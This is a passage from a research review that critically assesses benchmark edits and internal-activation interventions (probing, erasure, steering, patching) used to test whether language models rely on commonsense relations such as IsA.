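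The incomplete sentences show that some Winograd items contain clues to the answer. A group score of 40.4% without the objects is far above chance, so part of the 79.4% score probably doesn't come from knowledge about the objects. WinoGrande has fewer such clues, probably because its developers used an algorithm to filter them out.

RoBERTa might also have learned some of the facts from WinoGrande's roughly 40,000 training items. For example, one Winograd item depends on steel being strong, and a WinoGrande item mentions that a steel property was harder than a wooden one. To find out what models knew before this training, Elazar and colleagues tested them without it. They replaced the pronoun with the object it refers to, so that the sentence ended "because the trophy is too ___", and compared the probabilities of "large" and "small".

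| Model without further training | Winograd, group score | WinoGrande, group score | WinoGrande pairs with the same word chosen twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 23.9% | 12.5% | 86% |
| RoBERTa-large | 47.8% | 12.5% | 85% |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 57.6% | 20.8% | 76% |

The last column is calculated from the difference between ordinary accuracy and the group score. Random guessing would produce the same word twice in half of the pairs. In at least three quarters of the pairs, these models chose the same word regardless of which object the sentence named, which is why they scored below chance.

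Elazar and colleagues conclude that all the models perform at random without training and that the apparent progress came from the training data. That fits the WinoGrande scores but is too strong for the original Winograd sentences, on which two models did much better than chance. Elazar and colleagues discount those scores because the items contain clues, but ALBERT's group score was still 54.8% without the items that people could solve by simple association. The models may also have memorized some sentences, such as the one about the trophy, that have circulated widely on the web. The Winograd results could reflect a mixture of reliance, clues and recall, and the edits do not separate them.

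### Rotten apples and other exceptions

Apples are usually edible, but rotten apples are an exception. *Are Rotten Apples Edible?* (Do and Pavlick, 2021) introduced WinoVenti, a test built around such exceptions. Do and Pavlick found words that BERT-large associates with an object regardless of context, such as "edible" with "apple". Crowd workers then supplied a contrasting word, such as "inedible", which was kept only if BERT gave it a lower probability than the usual word. Workers also wrote pairs of contexts that differ in one word. For example, the next sentence should call the apple edible if Zeke says that it is delicious, and inedible if he says that it is rotten.

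On 2,176 such pairs, BERT-large was correct 89.8% of the time in typical contexts and 18.4% in exceptional ones. People were correct about 90% of the time in both.

The 18.4% looks worse than it is, because Do and Pavlick selected words that BERT already disfavoured. A fairer measure is how much the edit changed the model's choices. A model that is right in 89.8% of typical contexts chooses the exceptional word in the other 10.2%.

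| | Chooses the exceptional word in a typical context | Chooses it in an exceptional context | Effect of the edit in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 10.2% | 18.4% | 8.2 |
| RoBERTa-large | 18.7% | 29.2% | 10.5 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 22.3% | 32.4% | 10.1 |
| People | 8.9% | 90.2% | 81.3 |

The edit had a small effect on all three models. Their choices depended mainly on the usual association between the object and the word, which is a shortcut in this test. The edit could still have caused larger changes in the log-odds, because Do and Pavlick report only which word ranked higher, and a strong preference can weaken without changing the ranking.

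Further training did not fix the problem. A smaller BERT trained only on exceptions improved on new exceptions but got worse on typical cases. Training it on both improved its results on exceptions only slightly. Training seems to have affected which kind of word the model preferred more than it affected how the model used the context.

### Properties that pass from robins to wugs

If a model relies on IsA, it should be able to work out that a new kind of robin can fly. *COMPS* (Misra, Rayz and Ettinger, 2022) tested this on 22 models, from small relatives of BERT to the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. Each item tests whether a model gives a phrase such as "can fly" a higher probability after the right concept than after the wrong one, so guessing would score 50%.

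The first tests used plain sentences about real concepts. Models easily preferred "A bear can breathe" to "A bottle can breathe", but did much worse when the two concepts were similar, such as a walrus and a shark for the property "is a mammal". GPT-J, the best model, was right at most 76% of the time on similar pairs. In 53% of cases, it preferred the right concept to all four kinds of wrong concept, three similar and one random. That is far above the 6.25% expected from guessing, but it also means that much of the models' success came from broad differences, such as those between animals and objects.

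Next, the researchers introduced an invented word.

| Test | Example of the text before "can fly" | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, animals only | A robin / a penguin | 67.1% |
| Invented word | A wug is a robin / a penguin. Therefore, a wug | 68.9% |
| Distractor first | A dax is a penguin. A wug is a robin. Therefore, a wug / a dax | 59.2% |
| Distractor in between | A wug is a robin. A dax is a penguin. Therefore, a wug / a dax | 47.2% |

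The second row doesn't establish that the models pass properties from robins to wugs. "Robin" and "fly" are both in the text, so a model could succeed through the association between them and ignore the sentence about what a wug is. The models also got 41.3% of these items right when they had failed the matching plain item. If a model doesn't attribute flying to robins over penguins, it cannot have inferred that wugs fly because they are robins.

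The distractors remove this shortcut. Both versions of the text mention robins and penguins, and they differ only in whether the last sentence is about the wug or the dax, so the model has to use the stated IsA relation to choose. Accuracy fell sharply, and models tended to attribute the property to whichever invented word the text had introduced last. If that preference is equally strong in both sentence orders, averaging accuracy over the two orders cancels it out and leaves 53.2%, barely above chance.

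Among models that predict the next word, the problem was worse in larger ones. GPT-J was right only about 24% of the time with the distractor in between, even on properties it had attributed correctly in the plain sentences. On a smaller set of items, every version of GPT-3 was also below chance, including the largest, with 175 billion parameters. These models relied on position more than on the stated relation. Misra and colleagues did not test people, so their results don't show how many people the distractors would confuse. They also gave the models no instructions or examples, which might have helped.

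### Comparisons with invented words: RICA

*RICA* (Zhou, Khanna and colleagues, 2020) used invented words to test looser relations, many of them from ConceptNet. In one type of item, prindag is smaller than fluberg, and the model must predict whether prindag is "more" or "less" likely to fit into fluberg. The researchers then rephrased each item in several ways. For example, replacing "fit into" with "contain" reverses the right answer.

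Without further training, BERT, RoBERTa, BART, GPT-2 and ERNIE (a model with extra knowledge built in during training) all scored about 50%, the same as guessing. People scored 91.7%. When the researchers replaced the strange names with common first names in items about social situations, the models' scores hardly changed, so the strange names did not cause the low scores.

Rather than guessing at random, the models strongly preferred words with positive associations, such as "more" and "easier", which are about five times as common in books as their opposites. The two kinds of answer are equally frequent in RICA, so a model that always chooses "more" scores 50%. A score near 50% is therefore weak evidence about what the models knew, since their log-odds might still have moved toward the correct answer.

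After training, RoBERTa and ERNIE reached almost 90% on new items from the same automatic procedure, but stayed near 50% on 1,600 items that people had rephrased more freely. The models had apparently learned patterns specific to the generated sentences. A model that relied on the relation between size and fitting should have kept at least some of its improvement when the wording changed.

### Negation and misleading primes

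Some of the simplest edits add one word to a cloze prompt. Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, compared prompts such as "Birds can ___" with "Birds cannot ___" and found that the models of the time hardly distinguished them. They also put a misleading word in front, as in "Talk? Birds can ___", which often changed the model's answer.

Do and Pavlick describe similar behaviour in BERT-large, which gave the same top three answers, "cold", "long" and "empty", for "The shower is ___" and "The shower is not ___". These matching answers aren't necessarily a mistake, because some showers are cold and others are not. A better example is "A robin is not a ___", for which BERT's top two answers still included "bird", which makes the sentence false.

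Repeating "bird" after "not" suggests that the model used the association between "robin" and "bird" and ignored what the sentence claimed about them. The model failed to apply the negation, but it may still have the IsA relation, which is true whether or not the prompt contains "not". Misleading primes test a different weakness. Adding "Talk?" doesn't change the facts about birds, so a shift in the answer shows that the model is sensitive to an irrelevant word. The model may still use the relation when the prompt has no such word.

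### Helicopters, drums and owls

In *It Depends*, Ellinger and Groh (2025) tested newer models on pronouns in five languages, using eight ConceptNet relations. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek v3, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.1 8B. In one conversation, the text mentions a helicopter and a drum, and the user asks, "Why can it fly?" Only the helicopter fits. In another, the text also mentions an owl, so "it" could mean the helicopter or the owl.

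When only one object fitted, every model was scored correct more than 90% of the time in every language. The scoring was generous, though, because it accepted any reply that asked what the user meant and any hedged reply that mentioned at least one of the objects. Under a stricter standard, which required a reply to mention the right object and no other, average scores with the ordinary prompt ranged from 58.9% for DeepSeek v3 to 80.4% for Llama. Some of the lost points reflect wordy replies more than mistakes about what can fly.

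These results fit a model that relies on the relation, but an association between "helicopter" and "fly" would be enough to produce them. The study has no matched edit that would distinguish these explanations. Such an edit could keep the same objects and introduce a toy helicopter glued to a shelf.

The ambiguous questions mostly test how a model handles uncertainty. GPT-4o was correct on 81.1% of them in English, while GPT-4o-mini was below 13% in every language, usually because it answered about only one of the two objects. Training can raise these scores without teaching the model anything about the relations. After Llama was trained on examples about flying, its score on the other seven relations rose from 13.5% to 96.5%, and its most common response was to ask for clarification. The scoring accepts that response even if the model cannot tell which objects fit.

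### HellaSwag-Pro

In *HellaSwag-Pro*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test on 41 models. They started from HellaSwag, in which a model chooses the most plausible continuation of a short scene, and from a Chinese version they made. They turned each of 1,600 items into seven variants. In one original item, a woman walks to a barbell and grabs it, and the right continuation is that she lifts it over her head.

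| Variant | What changes | Difficulty for the models |
|---|---|---|
| Restatement | The wording of the scene and the right answer | Among the easiest |
| Causal inference | The question, which now asks for the reason | Among the easiest |
| Sentence ordering | The task, which is now to put the sentences in order | Among the easiest |
| Reverse conversion | The outcome is given, and the model chooses the scene | About 10% of the total loss |
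| Critical testing | The scene, so that none of the original answers fits | About 10% of the total loss |
| Scenario refinement | The scene, so that a different answer is right | Second hardest |
| Negation | "Will" becomes "will not" | Hardest, with 9.01% average accuracy |

The overall scores fell for every model but not for people.

| | Original items | Variants |
|---|---|---|
| People | 96.0% | 96.9% |
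| GPT-4o | 90.0% | 76.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 90.2% | 73.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89.2% | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 71.4% | 51.3% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the models lack a true understanding of commonsense knowledge. The averages alone cannot support that conclusion, because they combine edits that preserve the right answer with edits that change it. Restatement is the only variant that just rewords the item, and it reduced performance only slightly. Performance fell most on scenario refinement and negation, where the usual continuation is no longer right. That pattern resembles the WinoVenti results more than sensitivity to wording.

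GPT-4o's results also suggest that the original item and its variants test partly different things. It solved both the original and the variant in 69.3% of pairs, which means it was right on 77% of the variants when it had solved the original and on 68% when it hadn't. If solving both depended only on the same piece of knowledge, the difference should be much larger.

The negation items also have a problem, because their right answers conflict with how people ordinarily use negation. For "The lady will not", the right answer is the least plausible continuation, which is "swings and lands in her arms" in the barbell example. In ordinary English, people mention what someone will not do when there was some reason to expect it. For the open models, Li and colleagues counted the answer with the highest probability as the model's choice, so a model that predicts ordinary English well would get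 these items wrong. An accuracy of 9.01%, far below the 25% expected from guessing, fits this explanation. People may have done well because they treated the items as puzzles.

The scenario refinement example is also questionable. The woman decides not to lift the barbell, and the official answer is again that she swings and lands in her arms. "Pulls the barbell forward" seems at least as good. People checked every variant, and their high scores suggest that most items are sound. But the hardest categories need closer checking before anyone treats them as proof of a shortcut.

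The prompt also made a large difference. The open models averaged 44.8% on the variants when they answered directly, and 65.5% when they were given three worked examples and told to reason step by step in English. Some of the failures therefore came from how the models reached an answer rather than from missing knowledge.

### Which failures remain

The two studies from 2025 cover only some of the older failures, and neither repeats the original tests.

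| Older failure | Evidence from the 2025 studies |
|---|---|
| Choosing the wrong object for a pronoun | Largely gone when one object clearly fits, though the questions are easier than Winograd sentences |
| Changing the answer after a rewording | Small for ordinary restatements; neither study searched for the most harmful wording |
| Ignoring "not" | Still present in HellaSwag-Pro, but the items are partly to blame |
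| Following the usual association in an exceptional context | Still present in scenario refinement |
| Confusing causes with effects | Questions about reasons are among the easiest, but the wrong answers are not effects of the same event |
| Losing track of which invented word is a robin | Not tested |
| Preferring "more" to "less" in comparisons | Not tested |
| Following a misleading word before the prompt | Not tested |

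Ding and Zhang later tested models with questions in which the evidence contradicts common sense, similar to the exceptional contexts. The models' answers looked more like guesses than like a return to common sense.

The models in all of these studies are also well behind the leading ones of late 2026. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet date from 2024, and Qwen3-32B from 2025. Their failures don't show whether a current model would still attribute flying to the dax. A current model's success on the original items would also be hard to interpret, because many of those items have been public for years and could be in its training data. Repeating COMPS with new invented words and the same distractors would avoid part of that problem and test reliance on IsA more directly than either study from 2025.

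## What do edits to the model's internal activity add?

A researcher can test whether a model's answer depends on the information a probe reads by changing the hidden states as the model runs, while keeping the text the same.

### From the probe to the model's answer

The researcher trains a probe on one layer's hidden states, then runs the model on a new text up to that layer. They replace the hidden state *h* with an altered one, *h′*, for which the probe makes a different prediction. The remaining layers process *h′* instead of *h*, and the researcher compares the new answer with the original one. As with input edits, the change in log-odds measures the size of the effect.

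| Intervention | Where *h′* comes from | Expected result if the model relies on the relation |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure | *h* without the information the probe uses | The model answers less accurately |
| Setting a value | *h*, moved until the probe predicts another value | The answer changes to fit the new value |
| Activation patching | All or part of the hidden state from another text | The answer changes to fit the other text |

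Disabling attention heads, as Cui and colleagues did with BERT, is also an activation intervention, but it doesn't target what a probe reads.

Suppose that *h* = (2, 1) and that a linear probe uses the direction *w* = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. The probe's score is *w·h* = 2.0, and the probe predicts that the relation holds whenever the score is positive.

Erasure: *h′* = *h* − (*w·h*)*w* = (0.8, −0.6), with a score of 0

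Setting the opposite value: *h′* = *h* − 2(*w·h*)*w* = (−0.4, −2.2), with a score of −2.0

Both edits preserve the part of *h* at right angles to *w*. If the later layers use only that part, the model's answer will stay the same.

### Amnesic probing

Erasing one direction is often not enough, because a new probe may find the same property along another. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) therefore use iterative nullspace projection (INLP). They train a linear probe, erase the directions it uses, and repeat on what remains until a new probe is at most one percentage point more accurate than always guessing the most common label.

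They applied it to BERT's last layer and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. The properties they removed were grammatical categories and types of name, not commonsense relations. For comparison, they removed an equal number of random directions, because any large deletion could lower accuracy. In the experiment below, BERT could see the word it had to predict, so its accuracy was about 94% before any edit.

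| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy, random removal | Word accuracy, erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 264 | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 133 | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 93.9% | 94.3% |
| Grammatical links | 76.0% | 738 | 12.3% | 7.1% |

A probe detected phrase boundaries with far higher accuracy than the roughly 59% achieved by always guessing the most common label, yet erasing information about these boundaries did not reduce BERT's accuracy at predicting words it could see. When the word was hidden, erasure lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points, so the information was slightly useful. Across all six properties that Elazar and colleagues tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from erasure (0.085), though six properties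 are too few to establish much.

They also conclude that grammatical links are important for predicting words, but the evidence is weak. BERT's hidden states have 768 dimensions, so removing 738 directions leaves very little, and removing random directions was almost as harmful as erasing the grammatical links. When the words were hidden, both left an accuracy of 4.67%.

To check that erasure had removed only the intended property, the researchers gave BERT the correct labels back and retrained its output step. For parts of speech, word accuracy rose to 97.3%, higher than before the erasure. This is only moderate evidence that nothing else was removed, because the extra training and the labels could also have compensated for other damage.

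The average effect of an edit can hide large differences between words. When the researchers erased part-of-speech information with the target word hidden, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 16.6% on determiners such as "the", but only from 42.9% to 34.3% on nouns. A similar study of commonsense relations would need to measure accuracy on the answers that depend on the relation, not on all words.

Another problem is that erasing a property from an early layer may not keep it out of later ones. When Elazar and colleagues erased parts of speech from one of the first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers lost only about 6 to 13 points. INLP removes only what a linear probe can read, and later layers could apparently rebuild the property from what was left. The model may therefore still have used the property even if its answer doesn't change after an early erasure.

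### Setting a property to another value

Instead of erasing a property, Davies, Jiang and Zhai (2023), in *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models*, change the hidden state until it looks to the probe like a case with a different value. They adapted the method from adversarial attacks, which find small changes to an input that make a classifier give the wrong answer. Its simplest version takes one step:

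*h′* = *h* − ε · sign(gradient of the probe's loss for the new value)

The gradient shows how the probe's loss changes with a small change in each number in *h*. The edit moves every number by the same amount, ε, in whichever direction makes the new value more likely according to the probe. With ε = 0.1 and 768 numbers, the edit has a total length of about 2.8 (0.1 × √768). Another version takes many smaller steps but keeps every number within ε of its original value.

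This works with nonlinear probes, which have no single direction to erase. But the edit is designed to change the probe's prediction, and a flexible probe may respond to changes unrelated to the property.

### Removing too little or too much

An edit may have no effect because it left some of the property intact, or have an effect because it damaged something else. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, found that their probes gave some weight to other features even in a setup designed to favour learning only the intended concept. This is a reason to expect such damage. For example, an IsA probe might partly detect whether the second word is a general one like "animal". Erasing the information the probe uses would then also remove information about generality, and the model might answer badly for that reason.

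Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) measured both problems in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* They used sentences such as "The boy with the keys ___ the door", where BERT must choose between "locks" and "lock". The edits targeted the grammatical number of the subject ("boy") and should not have affected that of the other noun ("keys"). To check, they trained separate validation probes on different sentences, in which the two nouns' numbers were independent.

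Completeness measures how close the validation probe's prediction is to the intended one:

completeness, setting a value = 1 − *d*(prediction after the edit, intended value)

completeness, erasure = 1 − [*k* / (*k* − 1)] × *d*(prediction after the edit, equal probabilities)

Selectivity measures how little the prediction for the other property changes:

selectivity = 1 − *d*(prediction after the edit, prediction before it) / *m*

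Here *d* is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, *k* is the number of possible values, and *m* is the largest possible value of *d*. Suppose that after an edit the validation probe gives "plural" a probability of 0.9. If the goal was to make the subject plural, completeness is 0.9. If the goal was to erase its number, the probabilities should have been 0.5 each, so *d* is 0.4 and completeness is 0.2.

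The overall reliability score is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity. The table shows five of the six methods, each at the strength that gave it the highest reliability score in BERT's last layer.

| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Sets a value, using linear probes | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Sets a value with one gradient step | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
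| PGD | Sets a value with many gradient steps | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Erases, using linear probes | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Erases, using a linear method | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

None of the methods was reliable at every layer. The gradient methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable in the last three. Canby and colleagues suggest that the model may represent number less linearly in its earlier layers.

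INLP's completeness of 0.33 means the validation probe still gave one of the two values an average probability of about 0.83 after the supposed erasure. AlterRep uses the same linear probes as INLP but moves the hidden state to the other side of their boundaries, and its completeness was perfect. Canby and colleagues think erasure itself is the problem. Swapping "boy" for "boys" gives a normal sentence, but no sentence has a subject with no number, so an erased hidden state corresponds to no real input. The validation probes' training data contained no such states, so their predictions for these states may be unreliable, and the low score may partly reflect a flaw in the test.

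Erasing a commonsense relation from the model's internal activity would also be hard to match with an input edit. A text can describe Robin as a bird or as a fishing boat, but it is hard to imagine a text that mentions Robin and gives the model no way to judge whether Robin is a bird. Setting the relation to a different value does have a matching input edit, so a researcher can check whether the two edits change the answer in the same way.

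### ConceptNet relations in BERT and RoBERTa

Davies and colleagues tested BERT and RoBERTa on 14 ConceptNet relations from LAMA, a fill-in-the-blank benchmark. One prompt for the IsA relation is "A laser is a ___ which creates coherent light", and the expected answer is "device". For each relation, they trained a nonlinear probe to judge whether a candidate word was the right answer, using the last-layer hidden states for the blank and for that word.

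They then edited the blank's hidden state 14 times for each prompt, once with each relation's probe, so that the probe would predict that its relation did not hold. A competent model's answers to an IsA prompt should change after the IsA edit and stay the same after the 13 others. If R_j is the share of the model's top answers that remain after edit *j*, and *c* is the relation the prompt tests, the score is:

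competence = [(1 − R_c) + sum of the 13 other R_j] / 14

The researchers calculated this for the top answer, the top two and so on up to the top ten, and averaged the results.

| Model | Competence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.381 | 0.3099 |
| RoBERTa | 0.334 | 0.3094 |
| Answers change completely after every edit | 0.071 | – |
| Answers never change | 0.929 | – |
| Answers change completely after the right edit only | 1 | – |

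BERT and RoBERTa are almost equally accurate, but BERT has the higher competence score overall and on 12 of the 14 relations. Davies and colleagues conclude that both are much more competent than a model that doesn't distinguish the right relation from the others, which would score 0.071. They suggest that the models rely partly on the right relation and partly on spurious associations, which would explain why small changes in wording affect the models' answers so much.

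The score does not support that conclusion. Because 13 of the 14 edits should have no effect, a model that never changed its answers would score 0.929, far above BERT. BERT's score of 0.381 means that edits aimed at the wrong relations replaced, on average, between 59% and 67% of its top answers. For RoBERTa the range is 64% to 72%. A model would get the same score as BERT without distinguishing between relations if every edit, including the one aimed at the right relation, replaced 64% of its top answers. Reporting R_c separately from the other 13 values would show whether the right edit had a larger effect.

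Davies and colleagues edited BERT's last layer with one gradient step at ε = 0.1, which probably caused a lot of unintended damage. Canby and colleagues later measured a selectivity of 0.40 for almost the same edit, with ε = 0.112, although they tested grammatical number.

The probes may not have detected the relations either. The wrong words in their training data were answers to other prompts about the same relation. A probe could therefore reject "bird" for the laser prompt by comparing it with the word BERT was about to predict, without detecting anything about IsA. Editing the hidden state until such a probe predicts "no relation" would just push the state away from BERT's own answer.

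Davies and colleagues edited the last layer so that later layers could not restore the information they removed. But their edits, like Ding and Zhang's last-layer edits, come too late to show whether the model used the relation to find its answer. A large enough change in almost any direction can also alter the top answers, because only the output step remains.

### Steering from one answer to another

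Chanin, Hunter and Camburu (2023), in *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, edited earlier hidden states. Their method finds a direction for a relation together with a particular answer, such as "located in France". They begin by approximating how the model gets from the subject's hidden state *s* (for "Paris") to the answer's hidden state *o* (for "France"):

*o* ≈ *Ws* + *b*

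They estimate the matrix *W* from 20 example prompts by calculating how small changes in *s* affect *o*. They then run the approximation backwards to find which subject states would lead to "France":

*v*_France = average of *W*†(*o* − *b*), scaled to length 1

*W*† is an approximate inverse of *W* that keeps only 192 of its dimensions, compared with 4,096 in the hidden states of Llama 2 7B. The direction can serve as a probe, since subjects located in France should lie further along it. It can also change the answer. To move London to France, the researchers add this to the hidden state *h* of the subject's last token:

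β × |*h*| × (*v*_France − *v*_England)

The edit is made at every layer, with β set to 0.075 for Llama 2 7B and 0.05 for GPT-J. It succeeds if the new answer becomes more probable than the old one.

| Direction from | Llama 2 7B, probe accuracy | Llama 2 7B, successful edits | GPT-J, probe accuracy | GPT-J, successful edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted relation | 81% | 78% | 81% | 84% |
| Linear classifier | 73% | 69% | 75% | 76% |
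| Average hidden state | 70% | 55% | 73% | 56% |

Edits along an ordinary linear classifier's direction also changed most of the answers, so probes in these models often find information that affects the output. However, directions from earlier layers classified the relation less accurately but produced more successful edits.

The evidence about commonsense relations is limited. They make up 7 of the dataset's 39 relations and 337 of its 10,671 samples, while facts such as which country a city is in make up 89% of the samples. Chanin and colleagues don't report a separate success rate for edits to commonsense relations.

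A successful edit also doesn't show that the model relies on the relation for anything else. The direction for "located in France" might just make the word "France" more likely. A better test would be to move "robin" from "bird" to "fish" and then ask whether a robin has feathers or gills. If the model used the edited relation, its answer should change too.

### Edits that change only the probe's prediction

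Diera and Scherp tested the dictionary relations in Llama 3.1 8B and two smaller models by editing hidden states. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of features from a large set, with only a few active at a time. They trained a probe on these features and picked the ones with the largest weights for each relation (256 on Llama). They then either set those features to zero or added them to the hidden states for unrelated pairs.

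| Relation, Llama 3.1 8B | Added to unrelated pairs: increase in share assigned to the relation | Removed from related pairs: share that lost the right label |
|---|---|---|
| Antonymy | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| Hyponymy | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Hypernymy | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Synonymy | 0.66 | 0.24 |

Random features had less than a tenth of the effect. On GPT-2, adding features raised the share by at most 0.09, and removing them made at most 0.14 of the pairs lose their label. Diera and Scherp infer that Llama encodes hypernymy redundantly, because its features are easy to add but removing them often leaves the label unchanged. By the same reasoning, synonymy would be encoded even more redundantly.

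All these figures describe the probe's label, not Llama's answer. Diera and Scherp picked the features with the most weight in the probe, so changing them was almost certain to change the probe's prediction. They make no claim about Llama's output. To test whether Llama relies on these features, they would have to put the edited hidden state back into the model and ask it, for example, whether "hot" is the opposite of "cold".

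Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, edited Gemma 2 9B's internal activity to study a different kind of probe, one that distinguishes true from false statements. They ranked the model's features by their weight in the probe and by how strongly the model's choice between "True" and "False" responded to them. Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both rankings. They then removed groups of features and counted how many answers changed.

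| Features removed | Answers changed, five repeated runs | Answers changed, held-out statements |
|---|---|---|
| High on both lists | 10.5% | 12.2% |
| High on the probe's list only | 5.9% | 8.5% |
| Random | 1.0% | 1.0% |

Removing larger groups of the features on both lists changed up to 27% of the answers. Part of this advantage arises because the researchers chose those features for their influence on the output. The features important only to the probe also had some effect on the answers, well above that of random features. Removing them changed fewer answers than removing the shared features did, but shifted the probe's score almost five times as much. A large effect on a probe is therefore a poor guide to the effect on the model, and this could well apply to Diera and Scherp's features.

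### Category or similarity?

Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024), in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, come closest to testing reliance on IsA. They asked models, for example, whether robins are "daxable", given that birds are. A model could answer by checking whether a robin is a bird or by judging how similar the two concepts are. People seem to use similarity too, since participants in earlier experiments were more willing to extend a new property from birds to robins than to penguins, though they agreed that both are birds.

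The researchers tested four instruction-tuned models on 4,032 pairs of concepts. Half the pairs were related by category, and the rest included both similar concepts, such as birds and bees, and dissimilar ones, such as birds and cabinets. Depending on the model and the similarity measure used to choose the pairs, 79% to 90% of the answers followed the category. Models were also more inclined to answer "Yes" when the concepts were similar. The correlation was 0.59 to 0.68 for a similarity measure based on human judgements.

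Rodriguez and colleagues patched part of a hidden state from one question into another to find out what the models use internally. Their method, distributed alignment search, learns a rotation that describes the hidden state in new coordinates, then replaces only some of them. Suppose the original question is about birds and orchids, and the replacement coordinates come from a question about birds and robins. If those coordinates represent whether the second concept is a kind of the first, the answer should change from "No" to "Yes".

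The method has to be trained, so it could learn to produce the expected answers by itself. As a control, the researchers trained it to make the models prefer the irrelevant words "chart" and "view" instead of "Yes" and "No", and it always did worse on this task.

In the main test, the method was trained on a balanced mixture of pairs, then applied to pairs for which category and similarity favour different answers. The table gives, for the best position in each model, the share of patches that produced the answer expected from the category.

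| Model | Balanced pairs | Conflicting pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.85 | 0.67 |

These figures use the similarity measure based on human judgements. With a measure derived from text, the scores fell by only 0.03 to 0.05.

Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that category and similarity are entangled in the models. The drop suggests that the patched coordinates carry some information about similarity. But patching coordinates that represented only similarity would produce the wrong answer for nearly every conflicting pair, so a score of 0.63 or more means category has the larger influence. Some of the drop may also come from the models' ordinary mistakes on these pairs, since any answer that doesn't follow the category counts as a failure.

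The position of the effect strengthens the case for reliance. Patches had a large effect around the last token of the second concept, at about layer 10 in Mistral and layers 10 to 20 in Gemma 2 9B. In "is it true that robins are daxable?", the model processes "robins" before the final "daxable", which is the property the question asks about. The hidden state at "robins" therefore can't simply contain the finished answer. It can contain how robins relate to birds, and the later layers evidently use that information.

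A further test would patch the same coordinates into questions where the properties don't match, such as one that states that birds are daxable and asks whether robins "have feps". The answer should stay "No" even when the patch makes the second concept a kind of the first. A change to "Yes" would suggest that the coordinates represent a general tendency to agree.

### Readable directions with no detectable effect

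In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) asked when during training a readable direction begins to affect a model's answers. The study covered six Pythia models, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points in training. Its four groups of tasks tested simple answer formats, distractions and biases, not commonsense relations.

Linear probes could distinguish the right cases almost perfectly in every model (AUROC of at least 0.990) by training step 1,000, the earliest point tested. Xun then pushed the hidden state along the probe's direction and compared the effect with that of equally long pushes in random directions. The difference was too small to detect in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training step. Four of the other five effects were opposite to the expected direction, all within the first 2,000 steps, and the fifth disappeared by the next checkpoint. Chance alone would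 produce about two detectable differences in 48.

These results are weaker evidence against reliance than they appear, because the pushes may have been too small. The main results use a push of length 1 at a single place in the model. It changed the gap between the right answer's score and its closest rival's by at most 0.016. If the two answers had been equally likely, a change of that size would have raised the right answer's probability relative to its rival from 50% to only 50.4%. For the two largest models, the experiment's noise was 0.029 and 0.033, so it could not reliably have detected such a small effect.

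Xun replies that stronger pushes had no effect either, at any strength tested. In the 12-billion-parameter model at step 1,000, a push of length 1 was about 26 times the typical size of the hidden state's component along the probe's direction. By the end of training, the same push was less than half the typical size. But the later layers rescale the whole hidden state before using it, so even a push that was large along the probe's direction could still have been tiny compared with the rest of the state.

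Xun also reports that the effect at the end of training was at most 0.11% of this typical size in the three largest models, and concludes that the output depends less and less on the direction. That percentage divides a change in answer scores by a length inside the model, and the two have different units. It would also shrink as the typical size grew, even if each push had the same effect.

Another, simpler explanation for the early results is that the model couldn't yet do the task, so it had no correct behaviour that could depend on the direction. At step 1,000, the largest model's own answer scores hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones (an AUROC of 0.524, where guessing gives 0.5). A stronger test would start once the model can answer the questions and would scale each push to the length of the hidden state, as Chanin and colleagues did.
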